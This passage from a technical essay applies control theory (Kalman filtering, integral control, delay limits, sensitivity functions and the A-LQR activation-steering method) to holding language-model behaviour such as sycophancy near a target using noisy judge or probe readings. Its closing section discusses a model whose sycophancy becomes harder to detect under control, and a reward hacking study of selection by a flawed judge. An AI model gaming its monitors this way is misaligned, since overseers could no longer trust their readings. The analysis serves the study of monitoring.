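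In the long run, the LQG controller in the example keeps sycophancy near the target with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The same regulator acting on raw readings has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, but its dial movements are three times as large because it reacts to noise. Its total cost per batch is 31.5, against 14.7 with the filter. An integral rule that acts on raw readings with a loop gain of 0.25 achieves most of that reduction without a filter, with a cost of 15.1.

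Certainty equivalence therefore does not justify reacting at full strength to a raw score. Batini, Martin and Salmon describe the same effect in *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999), an article for the Bank of England. If a central bank sets interest rates by a simple rule based on measured output and inflation, its best response can be much weaker when measurement error is significant.

The conditions for the separation principle exclude many of the errors described so far. A constant offset in a judge's scores violates the condition that noise averages zero, and this filter cannot distinguish the offset from a real change in y. A limit on the dial makes the system nonlinear. The cost may also not be quadratic. If an operator mainly wants to avoid sycophancy above 30, the target should be lower when the estimate is less certain.

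### Doyle's counterexample

The guarantee also assumes that g is correct. *Control System Design* (Bernhardsson and Åström) notes that engineers used LQG design in the space programme and for aircraft, where good models are often available. The operator of a deployed language model has only an estimate of g, which may be off by a third or more.

A regulator that sees the full state tolerates such errors well. In continuous time, with the usual cost function, it stays stable if the true response is at least half the assumed one, with no upper limit. It also tolerates an extra lag of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle. These tolerances are called gain and phase margins. Postlethwaite (2000) explained in an email that controllers that act at intervals only approach these margins as they act more often. The regulator in the sycophancy example acts once per batch and becomes unstable when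 the true response exceeds 3.2 times the assumed one.

The combination of regulator and filter has no such guaranteed margins. Doyle (1978) proved this in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, using an unstable system with two internal quantities and a noisy reading of one of them. The design depends on two ratios: the weight on deviation relative to effort, and the intensity of the disturbance relative to the measurement noise. With both at 1, the loop becomes unstable if the system's true response to control is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than assumed. With both at 10,000, it becomes unstable if the response is 0.01% stronger than assumed.

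The weakness comes from the filter's prediction step, which uses the assumed response. If that response is wrong, every adjustment adds an error to the estimate, and the controller's next adjustment depends on that estimate. The separation principle rules out this interaction only when the model is exact. In this system, raising these two numbers makes the design more sensitive, though Doyle also pointed out that engineers often raised them believing it would make a design less sensitive.

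Many LQG loops are nevertheless robust. The filtered sycophancy loop stays stable until the true response is about 12 times the assumed one. This margin is wider than without the filter because the filter slows the controller's reactions and the system has no hidden second quantity. But the fact that a design is optimal is not evidence that it is robust, and Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each controller. He also suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise, which makes it less accurate under the assumed model but makes the loop more robust.

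### When the response is uncertain

Stability is a minimum requirement. An operator who knows that g is uncertain can also ask how strongly to act. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this question for economic policy. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a simple version of Brainard's model, in which a policymaker chooses one adjustment to minimise the expected squared miss.

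Let E be the deviation to remove and a the size of the adjustment. Suppose the response has a mean of ḡ and a standard deviation of σ_g. Then

expected squared miss = (E − ḡ·a)² + σ_g²·a² + variance of additive noise

The first term is the average miss. The second is the uncertainty that the adjustment itself introduces, which grows with the size of the adjustment. The additive noise does not depend on a, so it has no effect on the choice. The minimum is at

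a = ḡ·E / (ḡ² + σ_g²)

If the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best adjustment is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the naive adjustment, E/ḡ. In the sycophancy example, if g has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the best first move is 2.4 units instead of 3. This leaves sycophancy at 26 on average, but the expected squared miss is 180, compared with 225 for the full 3 units. The Banque de France quotes the Federal Reserve's Jerome Powell giving similar advice to someone unsure of a medicine's potency, which is to "start with a somewhat smaller dose".

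The formula also applies to variation between conversations. In the earlier example, where g was 15 in three quarters of conversations and −5 in the rest, the mean response is 10 and its standard deviation is 8.7, so the formula cuts the adjustment to 57% of the naive one. The average squared miss per conversation falls from 675 to 386, even though average sycophancy is now 33 rather than 20. A controller that uses only batch averages would never settle on this setting, because it would keep turning the dial until the average reached 20.

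Additive noise thus changes the estimate, while an uncertain response changes how strongly the controller should act on it. The table shows the optimal weights for the earlier example with R = 100. In its last two rows, the uncertain quantity takes a new random value in every batch.

| What the operator is unsure of | Weight on a new reading (L) | Loop gain (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.62 |
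| The reading (standard deviation 5, with drift of 2) | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| The response g (mean 10, standard deviation 5) | 1 | 0.55 |
| The carry-over A (mean 1, standard deviation 0.5) | 1 | 0.69 |

Uncertainty about the response lowers the loop gain by only 10%, because the penalty on effort already limits how strongly the controller acts. Uncertainty about carry-over raises the gain, because a deviation that might grow by an unpredictable amount is worth removing early. Barlevy likewise stresses that Brainard's principle is not general, and cites later work in which uncertainty calls for stronger action.

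Caution also leaves less error in a loop than in a single decision. If g is really 10, repeating Brainard's reduced correction takes sycophancy from 50 to 26, then 21.2, then 20.2. Batini, Martin and Salmon call spreading out the response in this way "gradualism". Each round also gives the operator more evidence about g, so the uncertainty that justified the caution should shrink if g is stable.

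Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, describe a case where caution backfires. Reacting less is right for a central bank if the public's expectations are fixed, but they depend partly on how the bank reacts. An operator could have a similar problem if users deliberately push the assistant towards some behaviour and learn how slowly the controller responds.

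### Activation-LQR

In April 2026, Skifstad and colleagues applied the regulator inside language models, in a method they call Activation-LQR or A-LQR. Like PID Steering, it puts layers in place of time, but it uses live readings. The state is the activation z(ℓ) of the latest token at layer ℓ. Each layer applies a complicated function φ, and the controller adds a vector u:

z(ℓ + 1) = φ(z(ℓ)) + u(ℓ)

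To get a linear model, the researchers average the activations over prompts with the wanted property, such as non-toxic ones. They then calculate each layer's Jacobian at that average, a matrix that describes how a small change in each input coordinate changes each output coordinate. The Jacobians replace A in the backward recursion, which gives a gain matrix K(ℓ) for each layer. The researchers choose the penalty matrices Q and R by trial and error.

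The setpoint comes from the same difference of averages that PID Steering uses. Let μ(ℓ) be the length of that difference at layer ℓ, and v(ℓ) its direction, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation along v is its feature strength, and the target for it is λ·μ(ℓ). A single number λ therefore sets the target for every layer, with an allowance for the different scale of activations in each. The feedback law is

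u(ℓ) = [λ·μ(ℓ) − v(ℓ)·z(ℓ)] · K(ℓ)v(ℓ)

The term in brackets is the error at the current activation. The direction K(ℓ)v(ℓ) is fixed in advance, and generally differs from v(ℓ) because the recursion accounts for how later layers will change the push. The target is a setpoint rather than a one-sided limit, so the controller pushes an activation already past it back towards the unwanted property.

### Are the layers linear enough?

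Recomputing the Jacobians for every token would be very slow, so A-LQR calculates the gains once and reuses them. Reusing them is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from one prompt to another. Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs, scoring how well their strongest output directions matched on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the layers between. For prompts about a single concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Jacobians also matched to some extent between different kinds of prompt, such as code and Japanese text, though less well than within each kind.

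The score compares the directions in which each Jacobian produces its largest outputs, but not the input changes that produce them, which also matter for control. Two Jacobians could score 1 and still respond to different input changes. The figure of 0.8 is so less direct evidence for reusing the gains than it appears, and the evidence is weakest in the middle layers.

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on the tracking error. Let δ(ℓ) be the distance between the activation and the average path that the controller is meant to follow. In simplified notation,

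δ(ℓ) ≤ C(ℓ, 1)·δ(1) + the sum over earlier layers i of C(ℓ, i + 1)·[ε(i) + ½L(i)·δ(i)²]

C(ℓ, i) is the largest factor by which a deviation can be multiplied between layer i and layer ℓ while the controller acts. The bound includes ε(i) because feeding a layer's average activation into that layer does not produce exactly the next layer's average. L(i) measures curvature, like L in Erramilli's bound for test adjustments. If the controller halves deviations at every layer and each layer adds at most 1 unit, the bound on the deviation approaches 2. If 90% of a deviation survives each layer, the bound approaches 10. If deviations grow from layer to layer, the bound grows too.

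A similar bound applies to the error in feature strength, but its proof assumes that the average path already has the target feature strength at every layer. The setpoint formula does not ensure this, because λ·μ depends on the distance between the two averages, not on the position of the wanted average. The theorem also assumes a controller that reacts to the whole deviation from the path, whereas the feedback law above reacts only to the part along v. Deviations in other directions can persist and affect the feature at later layers. For the same reason, A-LQR does not automatically have the classical regulator's stability margins. It does not need a Kalman filter, because software can read activations exactly.

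In ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. The researchers estimated L from the largest curvature they had observed in sample runs, so the result supports the formula only for typical behaviour, and the curvature on a new prompt could exceed the estimate. On Japanese and adversarial prompts, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable.

### Results on toxicity and truthfulness

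For comparison, Skifstad and colleagues built Setpoint-PID (S-PID), which applies proportional, integral and derivative action to the same live error. They used a classifier to measure toxicity in continuations of 1,000 prompts in each of five runs. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two judge models rated the answers, and the score is the share rated truthful multiplied by the share rated informative. The last column gives the general-knowledge score of the models steered for truthfulness.

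| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Truthfulness score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.16% | 8.95 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| | S-PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| | A-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 67.8 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.14% | 6.74 | 46.2 | 64.7 |
| | S-PID | 0.66% | 8.10 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| | A-LQR | 0.12% | 8.35 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | None | 3.72% | 8.61 | 55.3 | 82.8 |
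| | S-PID | 0.28% | 8.86 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| | A-LQR | 0.22% | 8.83 | 84.7 | 75.4 |

A-LQR reduced toxicity in all eight models tested, by a factor of 5 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 110 (Llama 3.2 1B). Its advantage over S-PID was clear on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but on Qwen 2.5 32B it was smaller than the variation between runs. Steering against toxicity changed MMLU scores by little more than a point in the seven models up to 32B. Perplexity usually rose by 0.2 to 3.3, but on Qwen 2.5 3B it rose from 9.0 to 22.4 under A-LQR and to 376 under S-PID.

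Steering for truthfulness reduced general accuracy more. On Qwen 2.5 32B, A-LQR raised the truthfulness score by 29 points but lowered MMLU by more than 7, and the 14B model had a similar loss. More truthful answers to trick questions may not be worth more wrong answers to ordinary ones. The steering directions also came from the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, so some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark.

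A second experiment used only highly toxic prompts and gave both controllers the same values of λ. At small values, S-PID reduced toxicity more. With λ = 1 on Gemma 2 2B, 4.5% of continuations were toxic under S-PID and 12.4% under A-LQR, compared with 33% without steering. A smaller reduction would be expected from A-LQR, because it penalises control effort and so stops short of the setpoint. At λ = 2, S-PID made Gemma's text incoherent, whereas A-LQR still worked.

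The same λ means a weaker push under A-LQR, so these results do not establish that it makes a better trade-off between toxicity and text quality. A fairer comparison is between settings with similar text quality, which the researchers measured by the share of distinct word pairs. On Llama 3 8B, A-LQR did better, leaving 1.3% of continuations toxic with a share of 0.55, against 2.7% and 0.54 for S-PID. On Gemma 2 2B, S-PID did better, with 0.4% and 0.58 against 1.0% and 0.56. Optimal control seems to help on some models, so an operator has reason to try S-PID, the simpler controller, too. The two run at about the same speed. On Llama 3 8B, both reduced output from 47 to about 34 tokens per second, and A-LQR also needed 2 gigabytes of memory for its gain matrices.

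Even a perfect tracking bound would limit only the error in v·z, an internal feature. It would not directly bound toxicity or truthfulness, which a classifier and judge models score. Another of the paper's tests shows how loosely a feature and the behaviour can be connected. The researchers steered a model towards football and church at once, with the same λ for both. At λ = 1, a judge model found football in 61% of the stories and church in 18%. At λ = 2.5, it found them in 90% and 62%. An operator who wants a guarantee about the behaviour also needs to bound the error between the feature and the behaviour, as work on learned sensors does.

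## How errors reach the behaviour

Feedback largely corrects for a wrong estimate of g, but it cannot correct for an offset in the reading, because the controller has nothing else to check the reading against. We can calculate both effects exactly for the integral rule from the running example.

### The error budget under integral control

After each batch the rule moves the dial by K(r − m), which moves sycophancy by k(r − m). Writing out m, with n for the noise in that batch's reading, gives

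y(t + 1) = y(t) + k·[r − c·y(t) − b − n(t)]

as long as the disturbance d stays constant. The noise averages zero, so on average y stops moving when the rest of the bracket is zero, at

y = (r − b)/c

Neither K nor g appears in this result. If every reading is 5 points too low (b = −5, c = 1) and the setpoint is 20, sycophancy settles at 25, and a higher gain only gets it there sooner. The average reading in the controller's log would be 20, with no sign of a problem. Åström (2020) proves in *Feedback Fundamentals* that a stable loop with integral action can only come to rest where the error is zero, even if the system is nonlinear. In this loop the error is r − m, so the proof does not establish that y reaches r.

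An operator who has calibrated the signal chooses r from estimates ĉ and b̂. For a target of 20, the setpoint is 20ĉ + b̂, and the behaviour misses the target by

[20·(ĉ − c) + (b̂ − b)]/c

If the operator believes that c is 1 when it is 0.9, sycophancy settles 2.2 points too high. With a target of 60, the same mistake would make it 6.7 points too high. An error in the offset b shifts sycophancy by the same amount at every target, so an operator who wants to hold a behaviour near zero should put most of the labelling effort into estimating b. Likewise, in the flag-rate correction, specificity mattered much more than sensitivity at low rates.

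Noise does not shift the average, but it keeps the behaviour moving around it. Let e be the deviation from the settling point. Then

e(t + 1) = (1 − ck)·e(t) − k·n(t)

In the long run the variance V of e is the same from one batch to the next, so V = (1 − ck)²V + k²σ². With c = 1 this gives

V = kσ²/(2 − k)

The table uses σ = 10. It also shows how far the behaviour lags if the disturbance rises by 1 point every batch, which is 1/k.

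| Loop gain k | Deviation left after five batches | Lag behind a steady drift | Standard deviation caused by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2 points | 5.8 points |
| 1 | None | 1 point | 10 points |
| 1.8 | 33%, with the opposite sign | 0.6 points | 30 points |

The deviation at any moment is a weighted sum of past noise, with weights k, k(1 − k), k(1 − k)² and so on. When k is below 1, this sum is an exponentially weighted average, which smooths the noise. Factories use such averages to detect small shifts in production, and *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) sets their alarm limits with the same factor, √(λ/(2 − λ)), where λ is the weight on the newest observation. At k = 1, only the latest reading has any weight, and all of its noise passes into sycophancy. At k = 1.8, the weights are 1.8, −1.44, 1.15 and so on, and the loop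 amplifies the noise threefold.

A low gain also slows the response to real changes, so it is not always better. Suppose sycophancy drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points per batch, on top of the noise in the readings. The total spread is then smallest at a loop gain of about 0.18, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. That gain is also the weight a Kalman filter with the same information would give each new reading.

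The operator can add these parts up. With an offset of −5, σ = 10, k = 0.2 and no drift, the average squared miss is 25 from the offset plus 11 from the noise, so the typical miss is 6 points. Halving the offset reduces the typical miss to 4.2 points without slowing the loop, whereas halving the gain reduces it only to 5.5 points and makes the loop half as fast.

### A wrong response and a late reading

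The true response g enters the error budget only through k, so a wrong estimate of g changes the loop's speed and stability but not where it settles. With c = 1, the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2. If K = 0.05, the swings don't grow until g exceeds 40, but noise becomes a problem well before that. At g = 36, the loop gain is 1.8 and noise of 10 points becomes a spread of 30.

When c is not 1, the condition is 0 < ck < 2. A signal twice as sensitive as the operator thinks therefore brings the loop as close to instability as an assistant that responds twice as strongly.

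Chip makers use almost the same loop in run-to-run controllers. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) models a machine's output as a linear function of its settings plus a disturbance. After each run, the controller updates its estimate of the offset with an exponentially weighted average and calculates the next settings from an assumed gain. This is an integral rule whose loop gain is the averaging weight times the true gain divided by the assumed gain. With a weight of 0.3, the loop stays stable as long as the true gain is less than about 6.7 times the assumed one. This limit assumes that each measurement arrives before the next run, but measuring a wafer takes time, so it often arrives later.

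Late readings are a more serious problem than a moderately wrong g. Suppose the controller acts on the reading from one batch earlier:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + k·[r − y(t − 1)]

With k = 0.5, sycophancy now goes 50, 35, 20, 12.5, 12.5, 16.25, 20, 21.9 instead of falling smoothly towards 20. It overshoots because the controller keeps lowering it for one batch after it has reached the setpoint. The swings die out only if k is below 1, half the previous limit, and overshoot is avoided only if k is at most 0.25. Noise also causes a wider spread, 16 points instead of 8 at k = 0.8 and σ = 10.

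Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, derived the exact limit for any delay. They were studying a way of training neural networks in which each update uses an out-of-date gradient, and the equation for their simplest case is the same as the one above. With a delay of τ steps, the loop is stable if

k < 2·sin(π/(4τ + 2))

The limit on the gain k is 0.62 for a delay of two steps, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, a gain of 0.2 led to rapid divergence when the delay was ten steps. An operator who adjusts the dial daily, using complaints that take a week to arrive, would have to keep k below 0.21.

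Delay doesn't change where the loop settles. *IGT-OMD* (2026), a paper on learning from delayed feedback, analyses a similar update with a constant feedback error and shows that the update converges to a biased value that does not depend on the step size. The proof uses a simple sufficient condition for stability, which here means keeping k below 1/(2τ). For long delays, this bound is about a third of the exact limit, so it leaves a reasonable margin for error in g.

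Miscounting the delay by one step can reverse a conclusion about stability. In *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), a controller corrected language-model agents' numerical answers to eight questions. The researchers later found that the delay labels in their data were one step higher than the actual lag. They had classed a loop with a gain of 1.5 and a delay label of 1 as unstable, which would be correct for a lag of one step, where the limit on the gain is 1. The actual lag was zero, so in the ideal model the loop is stable, and its errors alternate in sign and shrink. The researchers also caution that finite runs cannot establish whether a loop with real agents is stable.

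### What feedback suppresses and what it passes on

The budget so far treats a constant offset and random noise as separate cases. Engineers cover everything in between by treating each signal as a mixture of regular cycles, some slow and some fast, and calculating how much of each cycle reaches the output. Let H be the factor by which the controller and the system together multiply a cycle of a given frequency. With c = 1,

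y = S·d + T·(r − reading error)

S = 1/(1 + H)

T = H/(1 + H)

S is the sensitivity function and T is the complementary sensitivity function. For the integral rule, H = k/(z − 1), where the complex number z encodes the frequency. The value of z is 1 for a constant signal and −1 for one that alternates between high and low in successive batches. The table gives the sizes of S and T.

| How the disturbance or reading error varies | Disturbance that reaches y, k = 0.2 | Disturbance that reaches y, k = 0.5 | Reading error that reaches y, k = 0.2 | Reading error that reaches y, k = 0.5 |
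|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats every 50 batches | 55% | 25% | 87% | 98% |
| Repeats every 10 batches | 105% | 93% | 34% | 75% |
| Repeats every 4 batches | 110% | 126% | 16% | 45% |
| Alternates every batch | 111% | 133% | 11% | 33% |

Adding the two formulas gives S + T = 1 at every frequency, so S and T cannot both be below one half in size at the same frequency, whatever the controller. Their sizes can add up to more than 100%, as in the row for 10 batches, because the two effects are out of step. The controller receives only the sum of the behaviour and the reading error. If it cancels every slow change in that sum, it also cancels slow changes in the reading error, by moving the behaviour in the opposite direction.

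Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, explain why this limit is rarely a problem for engineers. Disturbances are mostly slow and measurement noise is mostly fast, so a designer can make the loop gain high at low frequencies and low at high ones. Random noise in a judge's scores fits this pattern, but many of the proxy errors described earlier are constant or change only as slowly as the mix of users does. Examples are a judge's constant false-alarm rate, a probe whose scale differs between languages, and mistakes that several judges share. Because the loop gain is high at low frequencies, feedback passes nearly all of these errors on to the behaviour. Retuning the controller cannot help much, because any setting that made it respond less to slow measurement errors would also make it correct slow disturbances less.

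The loop amplifies fast disturbances, as the figures above 100% show. This is the waterbed effect, in which reducing S at some frequencies raises it at others. For a broad class of systems that are stable without feedback, the logarithm of the size of S, added up over all frequencies, is zero, a result known as Bode's integral. A controller for these systems therefore cannot reduce sensitivity at every frequency. Delay raises the peak in S. With k = 0.5, a disturbance that repeats every seven batches reaches the behaviour at 1.1 times its original size if readings are prompt, and at 2.2 times if they are one batch late.

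The sensitivity function S also explains why a wrong g does so little harm. Åström shows that a small percentage change in the system's response changes the closed loop's response by S times that percentage. Under integral control, S is zero for a constant setpoint, so the closed loop's response to it doesn't change. Åström writes M for the peak of S, and shows that the system's response can grow by a factor of at least M/(M − 1) before the loop becomes unstable. In the running example, M is 1.33 at k = 0.5, so the factor is 4 and g can rise from 10 to 40, which matches the direct calculation.

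This reassurance applies to a simple rule that acts on raw readings. A filter that predicts each reading from an assumed response can be far more fragile, as Doyle's counterexample showed.

### When the observer converges and the target does not

Steering a model often takes a series of small edits to an activation, with an observer estimating the result after each one. Erramilli's *ObserverBench* derives an exact formula for how far this process ends up from its target, assuming that both the estimate and the true quantity are linear in the activation. The observer has to match the true quantity at the starting state and along the edit directions, and the formula gives the error that results when it doesn't.

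Let E₀ be the initial error according to the observer, which is the setpoint minus the estimate. Let g_obs be the change in the estimate per unit of edit, and g_true the change in the true quantity. Each edit leaves a fraction p = 1 − K·g_obs of the observed error, so after N edits the estimate has moved by (1 − pᴺ)·E₀. The true quantity has moved by g_true/g_obs times as much. Define two mismatches:

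s = true value − estimate, at the start

ρ = (g_true − g_obs)/g_obs

The true error after N edits, again measured as the setpoint minus the value, is then

pᴺ·E₀ − s − ρ·(1 − pᴺ)·E₀

The error in the behaviour has three terms: the error the observer still shows, the starting mismatch and the response mismatch. More edits shrink only the first.

In an example with E₀ = 1.0, s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, the setpoint is 1, the estimate starts at 0 and the true value starts at 0.2. After many edits, the estimate has risen by 1 and reached the setpoint, but the true value has risen by 1.25 to 1.45, which is 0.45 past the setpoint. Doubling the correction would double the part of this overshoot caused by the response mismatch, from 0.25 to 0.5, and leave the other 0.2 unchanged. If ρ had been −0.2, the two mismatches would have cancelled, and a test using only this correction would have found no error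 even though the observer was poor.

The response mismatch ρ measures how much the observer's estimate of an edit's effect differs from the effect on the true quantity. It shifts the point to which the loop converges, whereas an error in the operator's estimate of g affects only how fast the loop converges. For the simple signal m = c·y + b, where c is taken along the edit direction, ρ is 1/c − 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier result, (r − b)/c.

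A language model is not linear, so Erramilli tested the formula on 12 small transformers, each trained separately on sequences with two yes-or-no features. The true quantity was a weighted sum of the features plus, in some versions, a bonus when both were present. The controller edited the activation after the first of two blocks, and the edit passed through the second, nonlinear block. Each run had 15 edits with K = 0.35 and g_obs = 0.85, enough to reduce the error measured by the observer to about 0.5% of its initial value. Erramilli varied the starting mismatch, the response mismatch and the distance to the target, and measured g_true with small edits in both directions.

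The predicted final errors had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual ones and the right sign in 96.0% of conditions. On average they were off by 16.5% of the typical final error. After a linear adjustment fitted on the other 11 models, their average error was 0.063. Under the same procedure, predictions from the starting mismatch alone had an average error of 0.302. Predictions from the convergence factor p alone had an average error of 0.367, so an operator who checks only that the loop converges would be using the least informative of the three.

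These conditions were easy for the formula because the models were tiny, the features were known by construction, and none of the main comparisons hit a limit on the size of the edit. At the largest distances, the formula's error rose to about 20% of the typical final error. The experiment also did not test text generation, where each edited token affects the ones after it. Using the formula requires both s and g_true, which an operator can get only from trusted labels at more than one dial setting.

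A second test with the same models compared an observer that read the two features separately with one that also read their product. When the true quantity included the bonus, the observer with the product, used with its own edit direction, reduced the squared error over the whole run by 29.0%. It gave no reliable benefit when there was no bonus. Combining one observer with the other's edit direction made the loop unstable in 10 of the 12 models, because an edit that should have raised the estimate lowered it or left it unchanged. An operator who retrains a probe but keeps the old steering vector should therefore test the pair again, even if each worked well before.

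### Side effects that the target error does not show

A formula for one quantity does not cover an edit's other effects. Erramilli examined these effects in the *Mechanistic Tomography* experiments, using hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model produces a sequence of symbols from a randomly changing state that nobody sees directly. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can calculate exactly how likely each state is after every symbol, and can judge an observer's estimates against that correct answer. A language model's inferences about its user can't be checked this way because no such answer exists for them.

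Erramilli trained a small transformer on symbols from two independent hidden Markov models. A controller was meant to steer the transformer's belief about the state of one model, the target, without disturbing its belief about the other. Ten observers estimated the target belief with different kinds and amounts of error. One, for example, used only the latest symbol. The transformer, the controller and the edit direction were the same for all ten. Observers with larger errors gave larger control errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

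That result is a useful check, but it is limited evidence of how accurate an observer has to be, because the ten observers came from one model and differed by design. Contrary to the ranking, a linear probe trained on the activations sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact probabilities. The controller edits what the transformer represents, and the probe can match that representation more closely than the exact calculation, which describes what an ideal reader would believe.

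In another condition, Erramilli deliberately mixed the two beliefs, so that both the observer and the edit direction combined the target with half of the other belief. The average squared error in the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 achieved with a clean observer and direction. But movement in the other belief, which should have stayed fixed, rose from 0.037 to 0.079. An operator who looked only at the target would have counted the mixed controller as a success. Because the observer and the edit direction both changed, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the side effect.

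A sycophancy signal that partly measures warmth, like the scores from judges that count empathy as sycophancy, could have the same effect. The operator therefore needs to separately measure anything the loop should not change.

### Why the most accurate sensor can be the most fragile

An operator can reduce the reading errors that pass into the behaviour by choosing a more accurate observer, but that accuracy depends on the conditions in which the operator measured it. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved that an observer with the smallest error under the expected noise is more sensitive than it needs to be to a change in that noise. In their example, a vehicle finds its position using a camera and a learned model that turns images into positions, and the model's errors grow when it rains.

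Consider a filter that combines a prediction with each new reading, using a fixed weight. The weight determines the filter's average squared error under the expected noise and its sensitivity, which is how fast that error rises as the noise variance rises. It can be proved that the lowest sensitivity achievable within a given error limit strictly falls as the limit is relaxed. The Kalman filter is at one end of this trade-off, with the smallest error and the highest sensitivity. At the other end is a filter that ignores the readings, so sensor noise cannot affect it, but its estimate is poor.

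The filter from the previous section shows the size of the effect. It expected readings with a standard deviation of 5 and a drift of 2 points per batch, which gave a weight L of 0.33. For this filter,

average squared error = [(1 − L)²·(drift variance) + L²·(noise variance)] / [1 − (1 − L)²]

Each unit of noise variance therefore adds L/(2 − L) to the error, the same factor by which the integral rule passed noise into the behaviour. The table compares the optimal weight with a more cautious one.

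| Conditions | Typical error, L = 0.33 | Typical error, L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Noise doubles to a standard deviation of 10 | 4.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Drift doubles to 4 points per batch | 4.3 points | 5.6 points |

The cautious filter is slightly less accurate in the expected conditions but more accurate once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds about 6.7. It is robust to a noisier sensor only because it relies less on the sensor, which also makes it slower to respond to real changes. It therefore does considerably worse if users' behaviour starts to change faster. An operator has to decide whether a noisier sensor or faster-changing behaviour is more likely before calling either filter robust.

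Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated vehicle. The vehicle tracked its path better with the Kalman filter when the noise was as expected or slightly worse. When the noise variance was 25 times the expected value, a filter designed for robustness did better. They repeated the comparison with camera errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather. These errors did not follow the Gaussian distribution that the proof assumes, but of six filters, the most accurate in clear weather again lost the most accuracy in rain. In further calculations, the trade-off also held for the performance of the whole control loop, though they did not prove this.

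The title is broader than the theorem. The trade-off applies only to filters that are already the best of their kind, and a badly designed filter can be improved in both respects at once. The theorem also covers only changes in the amount of noise, so it doesn't apply to a sensor that develops an offset in the rain or a probe whose scale changes in a new language.

The theorem also leaves open how much accuracy an operator loses by gaining robustness. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied this for a harsher case, in which an adversary adds the worst possible error, up to a fixed size, to the readings. Their bounds on the extra estimation error depend on how strongly the state affects the measurements over time, which control engineers call observability. If a large change in the state barely moves the readings, an accurate filter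 has to magnify them, which also magnifies the adversary's error. For example, if a probe score moves by 1 when sycophancy moves by 5, the filter has to multiply the score by about 5, so an adversary who shifts the score by 1 shifts the estimate by about 5 points. In their simulations, the conflict between accuracy and robustness was worst for systems whose states were hard to observe. With a signal that responds strongly to the behaviour, an operator can have more accuracy and more robustness.

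## When control breaks the link between proxy and target

Most of the reading errors discussed so far stayed the same size whatever the controller did, but control can also create errors. An adjustment can lower a reading by making the assistant less sycophantic or by making its sycophancy harder to detect, and a controller that acts only on the reading responds to both in the same way. Millidge's critic raised this problem against feedback control of alignment, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

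### Choosing by a noisy score

The simplest case needs only random error and a choice. Suppose an operator chooses among many candidates, such as versions of a system prompt. Let y be the target behaviour, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 across the candidates, and let high values be good. The reading is m = y + e, where e is an independent Gaussian error with variance s². For a candidate with a reading of p, the probability of each possible y is proportional to

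exp(−y²/2) · exp(−(p − y)²/(2s²))

The first factor is how common that value of y is, and the second is how likely the error p − y is. Their product is largest where y = (p − y)/s². The product is also Gaussian, so its peak is its mean, and

expected y = p/(1 + s²)

If the error varies as much as the target (s = 1), only half of any apparent improvement is real. Calibration would not reveal this, because the error averages zero at every level of y, so a line fitted to readings at known levels would have a slope of 1 and no offset. The error no longer averages zero once the operator picks candidates for their readings.

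Suppose 100 system prompts have true sycophancy levels that average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and a judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 scores will typically be about 12, but the true level for that prompt will be about 21. If the error came from sampling, scoring the prompt on new conversations will give about 21. If the prompt's wording produces replies that the judge consistently scores too low, the new score will be about 12 again.

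With 10,000 prompts, the winning score would be about 3 and the true level about 16. The true level is better than before, but the overstatement has grown from 9 points to 14. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit on this growth. When an operator picks the best of K candidates, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v·log K)

where v bounds the variance of the error. Squaring the number of candidates therefore raises the bound by only about 40%. The result assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution.

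### When extreme errors are too common

Without that assumption, selecting more strongly can eliminate the gain. In this example, y is the same as before, but the judge's scores are exact except for one candidate in a thousand, whose score is 10 too high.

| Lowest reading accepted | Share of accepted candidates with the mistake | Average true y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |
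| 5 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Candidates that are truly 5 standard deviations above average are so rare that nearly every score of 5 comes from a measurement mistake. Because the mistake is unrelated to quality, the high-scoring candidates the operator selects are about average in quality.

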